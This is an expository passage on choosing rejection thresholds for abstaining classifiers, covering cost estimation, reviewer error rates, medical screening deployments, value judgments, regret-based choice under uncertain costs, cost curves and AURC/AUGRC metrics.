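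Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, builds an abstaining classifier from two points on the ROC curve, one with a strict threshold and one with a lenient one. The classifier answers "positive" if a case passes both thresholds, answers "negative" if it passes neither, and abstains if it passes only the lenient one.

As before, let a false negative cost a, a false positive b and an abstention r. Suppose the strict threshold drops slightly, so that a few cases move from "abstain" to "positive". Each one that really is positive saves r, and each one that is negative adds b − r. The change stops paying when the cases that move include (b − r)/r positives for every negative. With P positive and N negative cases in total, this happens where

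slope at the strict threshold = (b − r)/r × N/P

Lowering the lenient threshold moves cases from "negative" to "abstain". This saves a − r on each positive case and adds r on each negative one, so

slope at the lenient threshold = r/(a − r) × N/P

In the earlier screening example, a missed disease costs 10, a false alarm 2 and a referral 1. If one patient in ten has the disease, N/P is 9, and the two slopes are 9 and 1. The classifier refers patients whose probability of disease is between 0.10, which corresponds to the slope of 1, and 0.50, which corresponds to the slope of 9.

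An ROC curve from a finite test set is jagged, so Pietraszek replaces it with its convex hull, a chain of straight segments that passes over the dips in the curve. The thresholds that minimize cost are always at corners of the hull. A small change in costs usually leaves them unchanged, but a slightly larger one moves a threshold to the next corner and changes the decision on a whole block of cases, much as in the worked example.

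The method uses only the order of the scores, so they do not have to be calibrated, but it is limited to two classes. Pietraszek tested it with a simple probabilistic classifier on 15 public datasets, using 12 combinations of costs for each. In 152 of the 180 tests, the abstaining classifier had a significantly lower cost than the best classifier that never abstained. The number of rejected cases depended heavily on the cost of abstaining, which Pietraszek saw as a drawback when people have to estimate that cost.

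### When scores crowd near 1

The rejection rate is most sensitive to the threshold where scores are most common. Raising t by 0.01 rejects roughly another 0.01 × f(t) of the cases, and neural networks often give most cases scores close to 1. Ortiz also computed Gemini's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the five answer letters. The median was 0.97, and about 61% of the scores were 0.90 or higher. Lowering d from 0.10 to 0.03 would therefore reduce coverage by only about 11 percentage points. Whether each question in the remaining half was answered or rejected would depend on where d lay between 0 and 0.03, and few organizations could state their costs precisely enough to choose a value in that range.

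Scores that a language model states in words or numbers also tend to cluster on a few values. When Ortiz asked Gemini to state its confidence, raising the threshold from 0.54 to 0.71 cut coverage from 97.3% to 63.7%. Raising it to 0.83 made almost no difference, but at 0.92 coverage fell to 17.3%. Nearly all of that last drop came from 137 questions with a stated confidence between 0.90 and 0.92. No threshold would have given 40% coverage, although Ortiz describes the risk-coverage curve as smooth.

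Newer models show the same pattern. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68.4% of items, so any threshold on that score accepts either at least 68.4% of the items or none. The models in the study used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) treats the number of distinct values as a cap on the number of operating points, and warns that a score can rank answers well and still be of little use for setting a threshold.

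*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that small models put 87% to 97% of their numerical confidence ratings at the top of the scale. With such a model, the system rejects either at most 13% of the questions or all of them, whatever the penalty.

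## How are the costs of errors and abstentions estimated in practice?

To set the rejection penalty d, an organization has to find out what happens after an error and after an abstention. A rough estimate is usually good enough, as the worked example showed. But if it omits a major consequence, d can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### From a list of consequences to a ratio

Suppose a company sells spare parts for washing machines. Customers send a photograph of the broken part, and a classifier names the part to ship. When it abstains, a technician looks at the photograph instead.

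The company first lists what follows a wrong answer. In 60% of cases, the customer notices before fitting the part, and the exchange costs $50. In the other 40%, a repair visit fails and someone has to come back, which costs $300. An error costs 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 300, or $150 on average. After an abstention, a technician who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on the photograph, and the later shipment adds $2, so an abstention costs $12. If a correct answer costs nothing, d is 12/150, or 0.08, and the classifier should answer when it is at least 92% sure.

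The exchanges are the easiest errors to count because customers report them right away. If the company had counted only these, it would have estimated the cost of an error at $50 and d at 0.24.

The costs of errors and abstentions have to be in the same unit, which is harder when the consequences include lost sight or a shorter life. Health economists handle this with models of what happens to patients over many years. Srisubat, Kittrongsiri and colleagues (2023), for example, built a model of diabetic eye screening in Thailand to estimate patients' lifetime costs and outcomes. It combines a decision tree with a Markov model, which simulates patients moving between states of health from one period to the next.

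The company should then check the ratio on real cases with the people who answer for the results. It could show the head of customer service 100 photographs on which the classifier was about 92% sure. Shipping all the parts would mean about eight errors, costing $1,200, and having a technician check all the photographs would cost the same, so the manager should find the choice difficult. If the manager clearly prefers the checks, and would still prefer them at any error count above three, that threshold would be optimal at a penalty of 0.03, which puts the cost of an error at $400. Either the company's list of costs is missing something, such as customers who never return, or the manager is more cautious than the costs justify. If discussion doesn't settle which, the company has a range of penalties to work with.

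### When the reviewer can be wrong

So far the technician has always been right. If technicians name the wrong part for 4% of the photographs they receive, each abstention costs the $12 review plus 4% of $150, or $18 in total, and d rises to 0.12. In general, if a reviewer's error costs as much as the classifier's,

d = (cost of a review / cost of an error) + reviewers' error rate on the cases they receive

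The table applies this to the three least confident groups of the 1,000 cases. The classifier should answer the cases in the other two groups itself, even if reviewers never err.

| Confidence | Cases | Cost of answering | Cost of referring, no reviewer errors | Cost of referring, 4% errors | Cost of referring, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 120 | $1,800 | $1,440 | $2,160 | $6,840 |
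| 0.80 | 100 | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,800 | $5,700 |
| 0.60 | 80 | $4,800 | $960 | $1,440 | $4,560 |

With perfect reviewers, the company should refer all three groups. At a reviewer error rate of 4%, letting the classifier answer the group at 0.90 saves $360.

Reviewers probably make more errors on the hard cases, since a blurry photograph is also hard for a technician to judge. If technicians err on 30% of these cases, d is 57/150, or 0.38, and only the group at 0.60 is worth referring, which saves just $240. A company that kept referring the group at 0.80 as well would pay $14,310 per 1,000 cases, including the cost of the classifier's remaining errors, compared with $11,850 if the classifier answered every case.

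Referral is worthwhile when the classifier's probability of error exceeds the reviewer's by at least the price of a review divided by the price of an error, here eight percentage points. Cheaper reviews reduce that margin but not the reviewers' own errors. With a 30% error rate among the technicians, the abstention penalty d could not fall below 0.30 even if they worked for free.

The reviewers' error rate therefore has to be measured on the kind of case they will receive. A company could slip old low-confidence cases with known answers into the technicians' normal work. The technicians' accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor substitute, and so is a comparison of the average accuracy of people and machine. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by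 diabetes. At nine clinics in Thailand, specialists checked every image after the program did. The program detected 91.4% of the cases that threatened the patient's sight and the specialists detected 84.8%, with nearly equal rates of false alarms. The study shows that expert reviewers can miss many cases, but it doesn't show how they would do on the images that were hardest for the program.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that uses the confidence score of an existing diagnostic program to decide which cases to pass to a clinician. It uses past cases to estimate, for each score, whether the program or the clinician is more likely to be right, and defers to the clinician when the estimate favors the clinician.

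Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, which radiologists and five commercial programs had checked for signs of tuberculosis. All five programs were more accurate than the radiologists. For three of them, passing roughly one X-ray in three or four to a radiologist still raised specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the system correctly cleared, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss in detection. It did not improve the two strongest programs. The researchers even fitted a much more flexible rule to the test data itself, which gave the rule an unfair advantage, and still found almost nothing to gain. So a reviewer who is worse on average can still be worth consulting on some cases, but for those two programs the radiologists' reviews would not have been worthwhile at any price if the confidence score alone chose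 the cases.

### Eye screening in Thailand

An early field study showed how much an abstention can burden people who had no part in choosing the threshold. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a Google program to screen for diabetic eye disease. Nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The program could in principle give one in less than ten minutes.

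Google had designed the program to reject images below a certain quality to keep its answers accurate. Nurses often took the photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, and some had no car or found it hard to take time off work. Nurses also lost time trying to retake or edit photographs, and were frustrated when the program rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease.

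The cutoff protected accuracy, but it meant a trip and a lost day for the patients. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, so unnecessary referrals also took up appointments that others needed. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes how the team changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel. A change like this lowers the cost of an abstention without altering the classifier, and it's often easier than building a better one.

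Anyone estimating d from a clinic's records should separate referrals due to abstentions from those due to findings. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues report that 31.5% of 7,651 patients received a referral, but this total includes referrals for suspected disease and poor eyesight as well as for unusable images.

### Breast screening in Germany and Spain

In Germany, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to use a program made by Vara. The program marks the least suspicious examinations as normal and displays a warning if a radiologist is about to pass one of the most suspicious as clear. It gives no verdict on the rest, so these are its abstentions.

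The researchers calibrated the two thresholds on older German data so that about 60% of examinations would be marked normal and 1.5% would trigger a warning. Because they chose rates, the costs were only implicit.

Radiologists still read every examination, so when the program abstained they lost only the time that a normal mark might have saved. The median reading time was 30 seconds when the program gave no verdict and 16 seconds when it marked the examination normal. Some of that difference must be because the unmarked examinations were harder. Compared with ordinary double reading, radiologists using the program found 17.6% more cancers and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

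Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations marked normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above that of ordinary double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the work and false alarms for each cancer found in those examinations. In the group that used the software, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations marked normal. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, two radiologists would need about 3,400 hours to read them all, or roughly 170 hours per cancer found. The radiologists also recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer, or 94 for each cancer found. A screening program that stopped reading these examinations would be treating a missed cancer as a smaller loss than 170 hours of work and 94 false alarms.

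A trial in Córdoba, Spain, let a program classify some mammography examinations as normal without anyone looking at the images, although standard double reading continued alongside it as a check. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the program, Transpara, scored each of 31,301 examinations from 1 to 10. Under the new strategy, scores from 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the program's help. This cut readings by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 198 to 228. Recalls also rose by 14.8%, too much for the new strategy to count as no worse on that measure, according to the trial's abstract on cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026).

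These totals combine the effects of giving radiologists the program's help and of leaving some examinations unread. All the additional cancers were found in examinations that radiologists read with that help, which they could have had without leaving any examinations unread. The cutoff by itself saved 39,834 readings and missed 11 cancers that standard reading had caught, or about 3,600 readings saved per missed cancer.

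Even that figure is an average, but the best cutoff depends on the cases closest to it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives the counts for the same version of Transpara on a separate set of 117,709 examinations. Screening found 6 cancers among the 11,355 examinations with a score of 7 and 18 among the 12,303 with a score of 8, or about one in 1,900 and one in 700. If false alarms are ignored, a cutoff between 7 and 8 is the best choice only if missing such a cancer is as bad as having radiologists read between 700 and 1,900 more examinations. The implied penalty is between about 0.0005 and 0.0015. This range is approximate because each group had so few cancers.

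Sometimes the software vendor sets the thresholds. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes another Transpara scale, on which the vendor defines low, intermediate and elevated risk and expects 0.25, 4 and 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations, respectively. A clinic that read only the examinations in the upper two bands would be accepting the vendor's definition of low risk.

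Studies of AI in breast screening report reductions in reading workload from about 38% to 63%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, does not average them because the saving depends on the chosen threshold. The share of examinations removed also overstates the time saved, since the remaining ones take longer to read. In the German study, examinations without a normal mark took 67 seconds on average, so removing the 56.7% with the mark would cut reading time by only about 43%.

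Verboom and colleagues used older Dutch mammograms to test a strategy in which a program decides alone only when it is confident. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of examinations. How much reading time the strategy saves is also unknown. Verboom said in RSNA News' *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation* that finding out would take further research, ideally a prospective trial.

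### Costs that a fixed penalty leaves out

Each referral can lengthen the wait for everyone behind it, which a fixed penalty doesn't account for. In the spare parts example, if more referrals lengthen the wait from one day to three, at $2 a day, and the reviewer error rate is 4%, an abstention costs $22 and d rises from 0.12 to about 0.15. The higher penalty leads to fewer referrals, which shortens the wait again. The company has to look for a penalty that results in the same wait used to calculate it. If technicians can't take on more work, it needs a limit on referrals instead.

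Reviewers may also behave differently when they know that the machine has abstained. In the German study, radiologists could see in their list of cases which examinations the program had marked as normal. Eisemann and colleagues' figures give a cancer rate of 6.4 per 1,000 overall in the group that used the program, but 15.7 per 1,000 among examinations without the mark. A radiologist who knows this might look more carefully or recall too many women. The researchers suggest that the mark may also prevent some false alarms, because radiologists tend to go along with it.

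The researchers had not expected some radiologists to use the new program for examinations marked normal and then switch to their usual software for the others. They switched partly because the new program could not at first enlarge all four images at once, and partly because it made discussions with colleagues who used different software awkward. But the warnings about suspicious areas appeared only in the new program, so these radiologists went without them on the cases where they were most likely to matter. The switching also distorted the comparison between the two groups so badly that the researchers had to change their analysis.

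A reviewer error rate from old records may therefore be inaccurate once the system is running. Dvijotham and colleagues, for instance, used decisions that clinicians had made before CoDoC existed. A small trial with real referrals would give a better estimate.

Some people never come back after an abstention. Suppose 5% of patients with unusable eye images have a disease that needs treatment, and 30% of patients skip the second appointment. Each abstention then leads to 0.015 untreated cases on average, which adds 0.015 to d if one untreated case is the unit of cost. That addition would be small for the spare parts company, but it is ten times the highest penalty implied by the cutoff in the Spanish trial. These losses are easy to overlook because people who leave seldom explain why. The risk of losing someone may also grow with each abstention, so that a customer who tolerates one unanswered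 request gives up after the third.

### Is the ratio a value judgment?

The length of a review can be measured, but how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer is a value judgment. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether such judgments belong in a scientist's work. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they do. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, he reasoned, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

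Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Chow's rule has the same structure.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who face a decision apply their own values. A single hypothesis may matter to many decisions. For example, whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals, so no single standard for accepting the hypothesis would suit both uses.

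This division of work is sensible for classifiers. The earlier table of 1,000 cases is the kind of report Jeffrey had in mind. It contains no penalty, so a parts company and a hospital could both use it with different thresholds.

But a system that only reported probabilities would leave every decision to a person. In the spare parts example, 1,000 reviews cost $12,000 before counting any reviewer errors, slightly more than letting the classifier answer everything. The best policy at a reviewer error rate of 4% costs $7,290. For that saving, the classifier has to decide some cases without review, and someone must choose the threshold beforehand. Leaving out the option to abstain has the same effect here as setting d at 0.40 or more.

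Users of CoDoC set a weight for detecting disease relative to avoiding false alarms, and the choice can greatly affect the results. In a test on British mammograms, with the same diagnostic program and human readers, one setting referred 15% of cases to a radiologist, caught 64.4% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.5% of women without cancer. Another setting referred 34%, caught 72.6% of cancers and cleared 91.8% of women without cancer. Better measurements could make these numbers more precise but could not show which setting is right. Jeffrey is correct that the engineers need not choose the weight, since a health authority could, but if the authority does not, the engineers' default will apply.

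Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's and argued that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence amounts to accepting anything. Heather Douglas argued more concretely in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make uncertain choices long before they report a result. In studies of dioxin, for instance, pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumors. Counting too many tumors would make dioxin look more dangerous than it was, and counting too few would make it look safer.

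The data behind CoDoC depend on a similar choice about how long after a mammogram a cancer diagnosis still counts. In the British set, a woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months. In one of the American sets, the limit was 120 days. Human readers caught 67.6% of cancers in the British set and 96.7% in the American one. The patients and screening systems also differed, but the 39-month limit includes cancers that may not have been visible at the time of the mammogram. A probability of cancer therefore means something different under each definition, and a user who receives only the probability cannot adjust it to a different definition.

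Jeffrey's division of labor therefore only partly works. Engineers can leave the penalty to others, but they should explain what they counted as an error and whose costs they included. In the Thai clinics, leaving out the patient's lost working day would have understated the cost of abstaining.

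## How should the penalty be chosen when error costs are uncertain?

An organization often has to set the penalty d before it knows what an error costs. It may know how likely each possible cost is, it may know only the lowest and highest costs, or its managers may disagree about the costs. *On the Use of ROC Analysis for the Optimization of Abstaining Classifiers* describes the settings of abstaining classifiers as often rather ad hoc, probably in part because costs are uncertain. Chow's rule still applies, but someone has to decide which cost to use in it.

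Suppose a customs broker uses the classifier from the worked example to assign tariff codes to 1,000 shipments. A specialist can check a code for $15 and is always right. Correcting a wrong code later costs $50. The customs authority is considering a fine of $400 for each wrong code, including codes already filed, which would raise the cost of an error to $450. The broker has to choose a threshold before the authority decides.

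| Groups answered | Errors | Reviews | Cost if an error costs $50 | Cost if an error costs $450 | Average of the two | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $11,450 |
| 0.99 only | 5 | 500 | $7,750 | $9,750 | $8,750 | $4,200 |
| 0.95 and above | 15 | 300 | $5,250 | $11,250 | $8,250 | $1,700 |
| 0.90 and above | 27 | 180 | $4,050 | $14,850 | $9,450 | $5,100 |
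| 0.80 and above | 47 | 80 | $3,550 | $22,350 | $12,950 | $12,600 |
| All | 79 | 0 | $3,950 | $35,550 | $19,750 | $25,800 |

A policy's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best policy, given the true cost of an error. For example, if there is no fine, answering only the top group costs $7,750 and the best policy costs $3,550, so the regret is $4,200.

### When the probabilities are known

Suppose the fine has a 50% chance of coming into force. A shipment whose code has a probability e of being wrong then costs e × $250 on average if the classifier answers and $15 if it abstains. Answering is cheaper when e is below 15/250, so d is 0.06. The broker should answer the top two groups, at an expected cost of $8,250. In general,

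d = expected cost of an abstention / expected cost of an error

Calculating d separately for each scenario and averaging the results sets the penalty too high. The two ratios are 15/50, or 0.30, and 15/450, or 0.033, and their average is 0.167. A broker who used that figure would answer three groups and pay $9,450 on average, which is $1,200 more than with the correct d. Each ratio measures the cost of a review relative to the cost of an error, but an error costs nine times as much in the scenario with the fine, so the average gives that scenario too little weight. When the cost of a review is fixed, the averaged ratio is never below the correct d, so this method can lead to too many answers but never too few.

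The error penalty L from exam scoring doesn't have this problem if the cost of a review is fixed. In this example, L is 2.33 without the fine and 29 with it. The average is 15.67, which converts to a d of 0.06.

Averaging the ratios is correct when the cost of an error is known and only the cost of a review is uncertain. If an error costs $150 and a review costs $5 or $45 with equal chance, the ratios are again 0.033 and 0.30, but their average, 0.167, is now the right penalty because it equals the average review cost divided by the error cost, 25/150. The broker should then answer three groups. If both costs are uncertain, dividing the average review cost by the average error cost is still correct, even if the two costs tend to rise together.

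The average cost of an error has to include rare disasters. Suppose one error in 100 leads to a seized shipment and a loss of $20,000, while the other 99 cost $250 on average. The expected cost of an error is then about $448 and d falls to 0.034, so the broker should answer only the top group. A manager who thinks only of typical errors would miss this, because their cost has not changed. The risk may also be missing from the records, because a log of 100 errors has a 37% chance of containing no seizure.

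All of this assumes that an error costs the same for every shipment. If errors on the hardest goods cost more than other errors, a single average cost is too low for those goods and too high for the rest.

### When only a range is known

If the fine could be any amount up to $400 and nobody can say how likely each amount is, the broker could minimize the worst possible cost. Every policy that answers any shipments becomes more expensive as the fine rises, so this means assuming a $400 fine. The broker would then answer only the top group and pay at most $9,750.

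This is sensible for a company that would go bankrupt at $11,250. For most others it seems too cautious, because it depends only on the top of the range. Compared with answering two groups, it saves $1,500 if the fine is $400 and loses $2,500 if there is no fine.

The broker could instead minimize the largest regret by answering the top two groups. The regret is then $1,700 without a fine and $1,500 with the highest fine. Answering one group could lead to a regret of $4,200, and answering three could lead to $5,100. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the gap between the cost of any one policy and the cost of the best policy is always largest at one end. The cost of any one policy is a straight line when plotted against the cost of an error, while the cost of the best policy is a curve that flattens out.

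For a single shipment, the largest possible regret is 450e − 15 if the classifier answers and 15 − 50e if it abstains. These are equal when e is 30/500, or 0.06, so the rule uses the midpoint of the range, $250, as the cost of an error. The result can differ for a whole batch, because the fine is the same for every shipment in it, but here both versions lead to the same policy.

Minimizing regret depends heavily on the ends of the cost range, which are often the least reliable numbers. If the broker raised its upper limit for the cost of an error from $450 to anything above $720, the rule would switch to having the classifier answer only the top group. A manager who picks a high upper limit to be safe may therefore send another 200 shipments to a specialist.

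The result also depends on which cost is uncertain. In the earlier variation, an error costs $150 and a review costs between $5 and $45, so d has the same range, 0.033 to 0.30, but the policy with the smallest maximum regret is to answer three groups. A range for d is therefore not enough on its own to apply the rule.

### Regret when the answer itself is ambiguous

Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*, apply minimax regret (minimizing the largest regret) to a related problem, in which the costs are known but the data do not determine which answer is right. One of their examples is an employer deciding which job applicants to interview. A new applicant may have a combination of qualifications that no past applicant had. The data then give only a range for the applicant's score, where a positive score means the applicant should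 be interviewed.

If the whole interval is positive, the employer should offer an interview, and if it is all negative, the employer should not. The interesting case is an interval that contains both positive and negative values. Horowitz and Lee show that abstaining, for instance by asking for more material, then minimizes the largest regret if

regret from abstaining ≤ the smaller of the regrets from the two possible errors

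They measure regret against someone who knows the sign of the score. If the condition fails, the employer should take the action with the smallest regret.

Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, a pointless interview costs $200, and missing a good applicant costs $1,000. If asking for more material costs $150, the employer should ask. If it costs $250, the employer should interview every such applicant instead.

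When both errors cost the same, the condition holds whenever an abstention costs less than an error, while Chow's rule for two classes requires it to cost less than half as much. The condition is looser than Chow's rule because Horowitz and Lee consider random decisions only when abstention is impossible. In that case, their solution has the employer interview five out of six ambiguous applicants, chosen at random, with a largest expected regret of about $167. So if asking for material costs $180, the condition for abstaining holds, but deciding at random would reduce the largest expected regret. An employer willing to decide at random should abstain only when it costs less than about $167, the same limit that Chow's rule gives for these two error costs.

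Horowitz and Lee note that minimizing the largest regret is the same as minimizing the worst cost when both errors have the same cost and both correct decisions have the same cost. This equivalence does not hold for the broker, because even the best policy costs $6,200 more with the highest fine than with no fine.

### Break-even penalties

The broker may not need to estimate the cost of an error. It can find the error cost at which the best policy changes, then judge whether the true cost is above or below it.

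| Additional group answered | Extra errors | Reviews saved | Break-even d | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 | 500 | 0.01 | $1,500 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | $300 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 120 | 0.10 | $150 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 100 | 0.20 | $75 |
| 0.60 | 32 | 80 | 0.40 | $37.50 |

Answering three groups instead of two adds 12 errors and saves 120 reviews, so it is worthwhile only if d is above 0.10. At $15 a review, an error has to cost less than $150. Answering exactly two groups is best if an error costs between $150 and $300 on average. If the only uncertainty is whether a $400 fine will come into force, that range corresponds to a probability of the fine between 25% and 62.5%, so a broker who thinks the fine is about as likely as not can choose to answer two groups.

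The comparison can help even if the two costs are hard to express in the same unit, a difficulty Franc and colleagues also point out. A hospital's doctors may be able to judge whether 120 fewer reviews are worth 12 more missed diagnoses, even if they cannot say how many hours of a specialist's time equal one missed diagnosis.

Condessa and colleagues derive a general version for any two operating points. The break-even penalty is (β + 1)/2, where β describes the additional cases rejected at the operating point that rejects more. β ranges from −1, if all of those cases would have been correct, to 1, if all would have been errors. The break-even penalty is therefore the share of errors among the additional rejected cases. In going from three answered groups to two, the broker rejects 120 more cases, of which 12 would have been errors, so β is −0.8 and the break-even penalty is 0.10, as in the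 table.

Condessa and colleagues also tested two rejection methods on a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light for each pixel. For each share of rejected pixels, they calculated the penalty above which rejecting nothing would be better. In the worked example, this penalty is 0.21 for rejecting the 300 least confident cases, because doing so avoids 64 errors. But a policy that is better than answering everything may still not be the best one. At a penalty of 0.20, rejecting 300 cases gives a total loss equivalent to 75 errors, compared with 79 for answering everything and 63 for rejecting only 180.

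The same calculation can go wrong if it uses selective risk. *GCUL* (2026), which proposes a method for finding ambiguous cases in the classification of emotions in text, calculates the gain from rejection as

error rate without rejection − selective risk − penalty × rejection rate

This formula gives a break-even penalty of 0.26 for the 180 least confident cases. But rejecting them avoids 52 errors, so the true figure is 52/180, or 0.29. At a penalty of 0.27, someone using the formula would wrongly conclude that it is better to answer everything. The formula should use the overall error rate instead of selective risk, because the penalty is multiplied by a share of all cases.

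Some measures that seem to avoid costs still contain a penalty. Condessa and colleagues propose classification quality, the share of cases on which the system either answers correctly or rejects what would have been an error. Their formulas imply that choosing the threshold with the highest classification quality is the same as setting d to 0.5. The broker would then answer every shipment, which is the most expensive policy on average.

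### When people disagree

Friedel (2005) observes in *On Abstaining Classifiers* that many factors contribute to the costs and that people may rate each factor differently. More data may not resolve these differences. The broker's finance director might count only the $50 correction, while the compliance officer might think it is worth $450 to avoid each wrong code, with or without a fine, because wrong codes damage the company's standing with the authority.

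The first step is to check whether disagreement about the cost of an error changes which cases the classifier should answer. If three managers put that cost at $160, $200 and $280, their penalties run from 0.054 to 0.094, and all three should want to answer the top two groups. If one says $100 and another says $200, they disagree only about the 120 shipments at 0.90. They can discuss whether avoiding 120 reviews is worth 12 more wrong codes, which is much easier than agreeing on the cost of an error.

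If the disagreement matters, answering two groups is a reasonable compromise between the finance director and the compliance officer. By their own figures, it costs the director $1,700 more than their preferred policy and the officer $1,500 more. But averaging the managers' figures, or minimizing the largest regret, rewards exaggeration. Suppose three managers believe that an error costs $50, $200 and $450. The average is $233, so the broker answers two groups. If the third manager claims $5,000 instead, the average rises to $1,750 and the broker rejects every shipment.

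Taking the median prevents this. Each manager says how many groups to answer, and the broker uses the middle number. The three managers would say four, two and one, so the broker answers two groups. If the third manager said zero instead, the median would still be two. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, and it gives everyone an equal say. A company may not want that if some managers know much more about the consequences than others, and the people harmed by an error may not have a vote.

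Users can also put off the choice. Guan (2019) argues in *MOBA* that costs are hard to obtain and sometimes change over time. For a two-class problem, MOBA searches for pairs of thresholds and keeps every pair that no other pair beats on both types of error, within limits on how many cases of each class the classifier may reject. Users can pick one of these pairs once they know the costs. The broker's table of six policies has the same purpose. If the authority rejects the fine next month, the broker can move to the row that costs $3,550 without re-estimating anything.

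### Cost curves

A cost curve shows how a classifier's expected cost depends on error costs and class frequencies, across the full range of both. Drummond and Holte (2006) introduced the technique in *Cost Curves* for two-class classifiers that always answer.

With a single error cost, a cost curve for the worked example has d on the horizontal axis and total loss on the vertical axis. Each policy is a straight line. For example, the line for answering the top two groups starts at 15 errors and rises by 3 for every 0.01 increase in d. The classifier's cost curve follows the lowest line at each value of d and switches lines at the break-even penalties. Marking the range from 0.033 to 0.30 on the graph shows the broker that four policies are each best for part of it.

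A policy's regret, measured in errors, is the vertical gap between its line and the cost curve. At d = 0.30, the policy of answering two groups has a regret of 34 errors, or $1,700 at $50 per error.

Friedel extended cost curves to classifiers that abstain and whose two types of error have different costs. The resulting graph has three dimensions. One horizontal axis is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative, the other is the cost of an abstention divided by the cost of a false negative, and the height is the expected cost. Each pair of thresholds forms a plane, and the cost surface consists of the lowest plane at each point. Friedel also shows the surface as a flat map, with colors in place of height.

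In the earlier screening example, a missed disease cost 10, a false alarm 2 and a referral 1, which puts the hospital at 0.2 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second. If the hospital knows only that a referral costs between 0.5 and 2, its position on the second axis could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.2. The abstention zone closes at about 0.17 on this axis, and above that point the hospital should not refer anyone.

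The map can also be used to compare two classifiers. Subtracting one surface from the other shows which classifier has the lower cost at each point on the map, and by how much. If one has the lower cost everywhere, the hospital can discard the other without knowing any of the individual costs.

This version of the graph assumes that the share of positive cases is known. Friedel's other version lets that share vary too, but it is harder to read because each axis combines the class shares and the costs. In Friedel's example, lowering the share of positive cases from 50% to 40% moves the position on both axes even though the costs stay the same.

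### What AURC and AUGRC average over

Researchers often compare classifiers before anyone has decided how to use them, so they have no costs to plot. They usually summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, called AURC. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the expected selective risk when coverage is drawn uniformly at random. Traub and colleagues introduced AUGRC, which averages the overall error rate in the same way.

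In the worked example, AURC is 2.1% and AUGRC is 1.5% if tied cases enter in random order. Half the weight in both averages falls on coverages below 50%, where the broker would have a reason to operate only if an error were at least 100 times as bad as an abstention.

Traub and colleagues object that AURC, like the curve itself, gives too much weight to confident errors. Among 1,000 cases ranked by confidence, an error on the first raises AURC almost 11 times as much as an error on the 500th. With AUGRC the ratio is about two. The choice of metric can change which method looks best. In their experiments, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

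Other area measures have different biases. Rabanser and Papernot report that the area under the accuracy-coverage curve favors models that are accurate when they answer everything. E-AURC is meant to correct for this by subtracting the area for an ideal ranking of the same answers, but Traub and colleagues point out that the result still depends on the model's overall accuracy.

AUGRC also works with error measures other than right or wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose errors have different costs, describes this as only a partial solution to errors of unequal importance, because the motivation and tests for AUGRC come mainly from problems such as rare classes and image segmentation.

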